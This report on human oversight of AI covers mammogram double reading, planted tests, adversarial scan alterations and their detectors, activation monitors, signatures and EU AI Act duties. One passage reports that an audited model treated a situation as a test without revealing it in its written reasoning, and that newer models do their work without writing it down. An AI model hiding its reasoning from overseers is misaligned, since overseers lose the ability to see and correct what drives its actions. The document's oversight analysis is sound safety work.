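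Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. In a Dutch region, according to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings. The share of women called back for further tests rose from 3.0% to 3.6%. About 21% of the women called back on a single reading had cancer, but only about 13% of the extra ones did, so the extra callbacks produced more false alarms for each cancer found.

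When two reviewers disagree, a third opinion can reduce the number of cases flagged. In England, two readers independently judged the mammograms of 401,682 women, and a further decision, called arbitration, settled their disagreements. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports that the first reader wanted to call back 3.90% of women who had been screened before, and the final recall rate was 3.01%. For women at their first screening, the rate fell from 9.57% to 7.52%.

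How much a second reader adds depends on how often both miss the same things. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, 23% of the cancers found at screening in Norway were flagged by only one of the two readers, so a single reader could have missed them. But neither reader had flagged 735 of the 911 cancers found between screenings. Some of those tumours may have been invisible or absent at the time of screening, so they may not all have been mistakes.

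The Oslo figures allow a better estimate of ρ. Of the 230 cancers found by any method, one reading of the ordinary mammograms missed 84 and the other missed 78. If the misses had been independent, the two readings would have shared about 28 of them, but they shared 55. The correlation between their misses is therefore about 0.5. The ρ in the formula is the correlation between the evidence behind each answer, which isn't quite the same, but the result suggests that ρ for mammograms is far above 0.1. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of readers would improve d′ by only 41%.

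Reviewers of AI agents probably share errors too. Levy and colleagues found that when readers agreed on which step of a reasoning trace mattered, they were usually wrong. Employers can lower ρ by choosing reviewers with different expertise or by giving each reviewer a different display. For example, one reviewer could see the flickering comparison and another could see the agent's list of readings.

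Reviewers also have to work independently. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that second readers who don't know the first reader's decision call back more women and find more cancers than those who do. Yet British reporting systems let the second reader see that decision. An interface for overseers should hide each reviewer's verdict from the other until both have answered. This would also make reviewers less tempted to leave the job to each other, although a reviewer who knows a colleague is checking may still try less hard.

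It is unclear whether double reading helps with rare targets in particular. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

### Changing the criterion and reducing lapses

The easiest measure is to tell people to be careful. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this on 131 people. Participants classified 216 pictures on their own, either sorting shapes by a hidden rule or telling photographs from AI-generated images. In another session, they repeated the task with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered.

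One group learned that the system was good but could make errors, and that they should use it. The other group also heard that some errors might be obvious to people, that their intuition was a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

The warning did not help overall. Advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the unwarned group and by 0.85 in the warned group, a difference small enough to be chance. The loss was clearer when the advice was right, with the warned group gaining 0.13 less. When the advice was wrong, the warned group was misled slightly less, but not reliably so. Both groups followed the advice about 77% of the time. Results varied across the four versions of the experiment, and the warning seemed to help in one.

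A general warning gives people no new evidence about which piece of advice is wrong. At best it could have made them more reluctant to accept any advice, and here it barely had that effect. Warning radiologists that scans may be altered would probably help no more, unless the warning also included what to look for.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the work itself, for both agent developers and the organisations that use agents. They group the proposals by mechanism, while the table sorts some of them by the quantity each should mainly affect.

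| Proposal | What changes | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Batch review | The agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all its changes together | d′ |
| Pre-commitment | The overseer records a judgement before seeing the agent's | c |
| Role separation | The overseer is someone who gains nothing from approval | c |
| Bounded autonomy | The agent asks permission only where human judgement is needed | c and λ |
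| Action gating | The agent cannot take a serious step until someone has explicitly verified it | λ |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Nobody watches for too long | λ |

Bounded autonomy appears under both because it leaves overseers with fewer requests, which reduces tedium, and a larger share of those requests deserve a refusal, which should make overseers more willing to object.

Of these proposals, breaks have the longest record of supporting evidence, going back to Mackworth's observers, who kept up their performance when they alternated half-hour watches. Pre-commitment has weaker support, since it did not protect the final answers in the heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues.

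Slowing people down may also help less than hoped. Becker and colleagues review several attempts to make searches for rare targets more thorough. A forced delay before answering did not eliminate the prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. An eye tracker that showed people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at made no difference. Recording people on video improved their detection in general, but the prevalence effect remained.

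Some proposals collect evidence about the overseer. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or if the overseer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise, the overseer may have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. People may also learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a scan open for a minute without looking at it.

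### Planted tests

A planted test is a known manipulation or error that an employer inserts into normal work. Employers can use these tests to check whether overseers catch such things, remind them that targets exist, and inform them of misses they would otherwise rarely hear about. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They argue that planted tests keep working even when the overseer's own judgement has deteriorated.

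Airports have used planted tests on a large scale. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and tells the screener afterwards. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with the system than at airports without it, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. Airports that adopt the system may differ in other ways, and performance data from the US system are classified.

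High scores in these tests can overstate how well screeners detect real threats. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% either had visible flaws, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a weapon lying where no terrorist would put it. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the realistic ones was only about 82%. They may also have learned to look for signs that an image was fake rather than for weapons.

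A hospital that plants altered scans would face the same problem. If the planted scans come from a different archive or take longer to load, radiologists may recognise them without noticing the alteration. The hospital must also withdraw each planted scan as soon as the radiologist has answered, before anyone uses it to treat a patient.

Planted tests could improve detection just by making targets less rare. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 2 and considers both kinds of error equally bad. If one item in 1,000 is altered, an overseer using the best criterion catches fewer than 1% of altered items. If planted tests raise the share to one in 50, the best criterion is looser, and the overseer catches about 17%, with false alarms rising to about 16 in 10,000 unaltered items. Because the overseer doesn't know which altered items are planted, the looser criterion applies to the real ones as well.

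Becker and colleagues tested the effect directly. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and a T appeared on 10% of trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, either scattered through the session or grouped in the middle, helped them find more of the Ts in the other trials, and false alarms stayed very rare. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Feedback wasn't essential, which supports the idea that the added trials work mainly by making targets seem more common. Overseers would expect far fewer than one target in ten, so they may not benefit by the same amount.

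Planted tests need large numbers to measure detection accurately. If a hospital plants one altered scan in every 100, a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day will see about 100 of them a year. Someone who catches 80% in the long run would usually score between 72% and 88% on those 100, so the hospital could identify a very poor performer but not rank its staff. Combining results across the department gives a much better estimate of how well the oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, write that regulators face a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and expensive testing with real people. Planted tests are a fairly cheap way to test real people.

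Planting alterations of different strengths helps show why an overseer misses some of them. An overseer who misses obvious alterations has probably lost concentration, and a break might help. An overseer who catches the obvious ones but misses faint ones needs a better display.

The hospital also has to count false alarms on clean scans to calculate d′, but even d′ may not be quite fair. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, instructed 31 security officers to vary how readily they reported threats. The officers' measured d′ fell when they reported threats more readily, although it should have stayed the same. A hospital that ranked its overseers by d′ might therefore underrate those who speak up most readily.

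### Do people learn to find only the planted kind?

A common objection to planted tests is that people will get better at finding only what the employer plants. Becker and colleagues provide strong evidence for this. In their second experiment, 160 students searched for two rare targets, a T and an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were Ts and how many were Os. The table shows how much the hit rate for a target improved, in standard deviations of the differences between participants.

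| Share of planted targets that matched | Improvement |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not reliably different from zero) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

When every planted target was a T, people got no better at finding an O. Eye tracking suggested why. The tests led people to look first at items that resembled the target planted most often, but they still looked at about the same number of items as before.

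The objection is weaker for some planted tests. The letters were chosen to have nothing in common, whereas two kinds of image tampering may both leave an odd grain. In an earlier experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, planted guns and knives helped people find other guns and knives they hadn't been shown. Planting one letter also didn't make people reliably worse at finding the other. Becker and colleagues think a varied set of planted weapons might make people better at finding weapons in general, but nobody has shown this yet.

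Employers can reduce the problem by planting many kinds of manipulation and changing the mixture often. They should also hold some kinds back from training and report the hit rate for those separately. In Sterchi and colleagues' test, half the forbidden items were familiar from training and half were new. The hit rate on unfamiliar kinds is a better guide to how overseers would handle a manipulation that nobody at the hospital has thought of, but it is still optimistic because someone there devised the test items.

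Planted tests can also reveal which kinds of manipulation people cannot learn to find. If overseers, even after feedback, flag scans with one kind of planted alteration no more often than clean scans, more practice is unlikely to help. The hospital should then check whether the alteration reaches their screens at all.

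## Dividing detection between machines and people

Software can search for alterations that people cannot learn to see. In the usual design, an automated monitor screens every item, and people judge only the items it flags. The monitor is software, often another model, that inspects inputs, reasoning or actions. Its detection rate does not fall with time on task, as a person's does, and its threshold for flagging an item stays where somebody sets it. It is therefore better suited to repetitive screening than a radiologist with forty scans to approve.

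### What screening leaves for people

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 scans are altered, and that a monitor has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average, it divides the scans like this:

| | Altered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |

The monitor catches 95% of altered scans, but only 8.7% of the scans it flags are altered. Clean scans outnumber altered ones by 999 to 1, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces more than ten false alarms for every altered scan caught.

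The flagged pile is still a much better place to look, because about one scan in 12 is altered, compared with one in 1,000 at the start. That should weaken the prevalence effect. For an overseer with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, the higher prevalence raises the hit rate at the best criterion from under 1% to about 43%. A radiologist who checks only the flagged scans instead of all 10,000 could also spend about 90 times as long on each one.

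The radiologist's contribution depends on how well they can tell altered scans from clean ones among those flagged. The table assumes the radiologist has no bias toward calling a scan altered or clean.

| Radiologist's d′ | Altered scans confirmed | Clean scans wrongly confirmed | Share of confirmed scans that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 50.0 | 8.7% |
| 1 | 6.6 | 30.8 | 17.6% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 33.5% |
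| 3 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 57.0% |

A radiologist with a d′ of zero does no better than tossing a coin for each alarm. Tossing a coin would dismiss half the alarms, including half of the altered scans that the monitor found, and the remaining alarms would be no more likely to be right. Confirming every alarm would avoid that loss, but it would make the radiologist's review unnecessary.

A radiologist who sees only a flagged scan and the word "suspicious" may well have a d′ near zero. Every flagged scan carries the same alarm, so the alarm can't help the radiologist tell them apart. The radiologist needs evidence that a person can assess. If the hospital has a trusted copy of the scan, the screen can alternate it with the flagged version. Otherwise, the radiologist can read the scan without seeing the agent's report and say whether it shows a bleed. That independent reading can prevent the harm even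 if the alteration remains invisible.

Scans that cause false alarms may also look odd to people. If so, the radiologist's d′ would be lower in the flagged pile than in a test with ordinary clean scans.

Reviewing the alarms cannot recover anything the monitor missed:

overall hit rate = monitor's hit rate × overseer's hit rate on flagged items

With a d′ of 2, the overall hit rate is 95% × 84%, or 80%, while the overall false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.16%. The review therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses. Even a perfect overseer could not raise the overall hit rate above 95%.

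Nobody looks at an altered scan that the monitor lets through, and spot checks would rarely find one. A random sample of 500 unflagged scans would include an altered one only about 2.5% of the time. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, also objects that reviewers see a sampled decision only after it has taken effect, and that unnoticed errors may harm people whose cases aren't sampled. Planted tests give a better estimate of what the monitor misses, at least for the kinds of alteration planted.

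### A detector for altered medical images

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that reuses the diagnostic model instead of training another one. It adds faint random noise to an image and runs the model again. The noise changes the model's answer only slightly on a clean image, but on an altered image it disrupts the alteration, so the answer tends to move back toward the model's answer for the original.

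The detector repeats this eight times and raises an alarm if the median change is above a threshold. The standard threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes that noise causes in clean images.

The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, with three diagnostic models and four types of attack. Across the 36 combinations, the hit rate averaged 94.8% and the false-alarm rate 3.0%, or a d′ of about 3.5. Hit rates ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%, and the abstract reports only the highest figure.

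Three of the four attacks changed pixels by at most about 1% of the brightness range, or 2.5 steps out of 255. In the bird-photograph study, people flagged fewer than half of the images at ε = 2. The detector therefore does well on changes that people often miss.

Stronger noise exposes more alterations but also disturbs more clean images. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska advise setting the noise and the threshold according to whether false alarms or misses matter more. The table shows roughly how a detector with a d′ of 3.5 could perform at a hospital with 10 altered scans in 10,000. The 3% row uses the measured averages, and the other rows assume bell curves of equal width.

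| False-alarm rate | Altered scans flagged | Clean scans flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.6 | 10 | 40% |
| 1% | 8.8 | 100 | 8.1% |
| 3% | 9.5 | 300 | 3.1% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 999 | 1.0% |

At 3%, people would have about 309 flagged scans to judge, nearly three times as many as in the earlier example, and the number of altered scans caught would be the same.

The averages leave out images the model had already misread and attacks that failed to change its answer. When the researchers included these for one model on chest X-rays, the hit rate fell to 86.1%, with false alarms still at 3.0%. Some of that drop is harmless, because a failed attack doesn't change the diagnosis.

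The same test had a hit rate of 98.0% on the 429 of 624 images for which the model's answer to the original was close to the correct one. A hospital couldn't select scans this way, because it would need the untouched original and the correct diagnosis. All the models also chose between only two answers, healthy or diseased, which is much simpler than writing a report.

The detector's output could give a radiologist something to assess. If the model classifies a scan as healthy but switches to diseased once the noise is added, the screen can show both results, and the radiologist can check the scan for signs of disease.

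### How people use a machine's verdict

People don't always give a machine's advice the weight it deserves. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied this by asking participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants earned more for accurate answers.

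When the AI's estimate was above 69% or below 33%, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. They gave it too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements they rated definitely false, 29% were true. But when the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment was useful there.

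Seeing the AI's estimates also reduced participants' effort by roughly a tenth overall, though this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true.

A further test with about 2,000 people compared several ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
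|---|---|---|
| People | No AI estimate for the statement | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI | | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No AI estimate for the statement | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's estimate | 74.9% |

The best designs let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for the remaining cases made a difference of only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

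This result supports dividing cases between machines and people, but it may not carry over to tampering. About 65% of the statements were true, so neither answer was rare. Participants could also look up the facts, whereas a radiologist can't look up whether a pixel is two steps too bright. A confident radiologist might dismiss an alarm because the scan looks normal, but a faintly altered scan would look normal too.

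Other studies have found people relying too much on machines. The EDPS cites one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. A plausible explanation of an alarm is therefore a poor substitute for evidence the overseer can check.

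People may defer to a monitor most when they feel unqualified to disagree with it, and least when the task resembles one they already do. If so, a new clerk could trust the same monitor too much and a senior radiologist could trust it too little.

A machine can reduce both problems by indicating when its answer is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) call this ability metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the difference, in standard deviations, between the machine's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong. This measure works like d′, except that the signal to detect is the machine's own error.

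Their formula for the combined accuracy of a person and a machine shows how much this can matter. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and follows the machine whenever its confidence indicates that it is more likely to be right than they are. The formula assumes that the person's errors and the machine's are independent.

| Machine's accuracy | Metacognitive sensitivity | Accuracy together |
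|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 81% |
| 75% | 2.0 | 86% |

A less accurate machine can be the better partner if the person can tell when to overrule it. Li and Steyvers tested this on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and named the most common colour. People did better when the advice came with more informative confidence scores, and a less accurate machine could sometimes help more than a more accurate one.

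The benefit disappears if the person is only guessing, because they should then accept the machine's answer however confident it is. A radiologist who can't distinguish altered scans from clean ones, for example, has no reason to overrule the monitor, even when its confidence score is low. The hospital could still use the scores to decide which alarms a technician should investigate first.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

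A person reading an agent's reasoning trace may also miss what drove the agent's behaviour, because the trace may leave it out. A monitor can instead inspect the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this is becoming more urgent because recent models do more of their work without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

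A language model's activations are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate them into text. One copy of the model turns the activations into a description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers.

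The researchers used these descriptions when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although an overseer reading only what the model wrote would have had no evidence of this.

Nobody can check such a description by comparing it with the original, because the original is only numbers. Training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. An overseer should do something similar, for example by searching the agent's inputs for an instruction that a description mentions but the reasoning trace doesn't.

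Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Like image detectors, monitors of internal activity can also produce many false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. At a rate of 1%, an agent that takes 10,000 harmless steps would set off 100 false alarms.

### Safeguards that do not depend on detection

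A hospital can also limit the damage from manipulations that nobody notices. As a rough calculation,

expected harm = number of altered items × share that nobody catches × harm from each

If 10 scans are altered and the overall hit rate is 80%, two go undetected. Raising the hit rate to 90% would halve the expected harm, and so would a rule that halved the harm an altered scan can do. The rule would still halve the expected harm even if the true hit rate turned out to be far below 80%.

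For example, the hospital could let the radiologist's agent move a patient up the queue based on any scan, but down only after somebody has verified the scan. An alteration that hides a bleed would then leave the patient in the same place in the queue, even if the monitor and the radiologist both missed the alteration.

The EDPS wants systems to have built-in safeguards that stop them from operating beyond their intended function. It warns against assuming that a system will hand control to a person when a case is unusual, because it may have no mechanism to do so. Relying on such a handover is particularly risky with an altered scan, since the system may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

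Limits like these sit outside the model, in the software that turns its outputs into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness can also pause for approval before certain actions, but the paper lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the risks of AI agents. Unlike a rule that forbids an action, a request for approval depends on a person paying attention and noticing the problem.

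Verifying sources is another safeguard. A scanner can attach a digital signature to each image, which is a code computed from the image and a secret key. Software checks the signature before the agent reads the scan, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed by one brightness step. Nobody has to see the alteration or guess its effect. If the check fails or there is no signature, the hospital can treat the scan as unverified and restrict what the agent does with it.

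A valid signature shows only that the image hasn't changed since the scanner signed it. It doesn't show that the scan belongs to the right patient or that the scanner was working properly. Routine compression or resizing breaks the signature, so any software that processes the image has to check the existing signature and sign the result. Older scanners may not be able to sign images. If 5% of the 10,000 scans arrived without a valid signature, people would have 500 to verify, more than four times as many as the 109 the monitor flagged.

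Scans from other hospitals are harder still, because both hospitals must agree on whose signatures to trust. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that controls on agents working across organisations increasingly depend on shared rules and public infrastructure that no single organisation controls.

Limits on action have drawbacks even when nobody is tampering. If the agent can't move patients with healthy scans down the queue, urgent patients behind them wait longer. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate delays one clean scan in a hundred, but this rule affects every clean scan that nobody has verified. The rule is worthwhile only if verification takes little effort or the possible harm is serious. A hospital might reasonably apply it to suspected bleeds and not to routine check-ups.

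People also have to decide which harms matter and which exceptions to allow, since a signature can't be used to settle those questions. An untouched scan can still lead to a bad decision, for instance if the hospital uses the agent's estimates to ration care unfairly. The EDPS argues that oversight involves ethical judgement as well as technical checks. Making these judgements is a better use of people than searching for faint grain, because they can examine an action's purpose and likely effects.

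People aren't automatically good at this either. The EDPS describes a study on recruitment and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals. The participants were no more likely to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer that leaves judgements of harm to its overseers therefore has to give them clear criteria and make it safe for them to object.

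### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The article also requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

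Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone may not help much, because warning people about an AI system's errors made little difference in Peters and Scharlau's experiment.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, so detecting manipulated inputs isn't left entirely to overseers. Where appropriate, this includes technical measures to prevent and detect inputs designed to make a model err. A provider that relied on a radiologist to spot invisible changes would therefore have trouble meeting either Article 15 or the human oversight requirements in Article 14.

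These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the duties it postponed. The new dates are in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026:

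| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The radiologist's agent would probably count as a medical device, so its provider would have until August 2028.

The EDPS's 2025 analysis, which by its own account does not interpret the law, explains how an organisation can appoint an overseer and still have no effective oversight. In Poland, for example, advisers at job centres had the authority to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories. But they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

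The EDPS thinks organisations should treat a system as if it made decisions by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. It also agrees with Green that human oversight cannot make up for a defective system, and it wants institutions to review such systems before anyone uses them.

If an overseer misses something, the EDPS recommends investigating the whole system instead of blaming one person. A hospital that disciplined its radiologist for approving an altered scan might never ask whether anything on the screen could have revealed the alteration.

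The EDPS also calls for standard ways to measure how well human oversight works. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the Act's official technical standards. They published one on quality management in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A provider therefore can't yet cite an official standard on human oversight as proof that its design meets Article 14.
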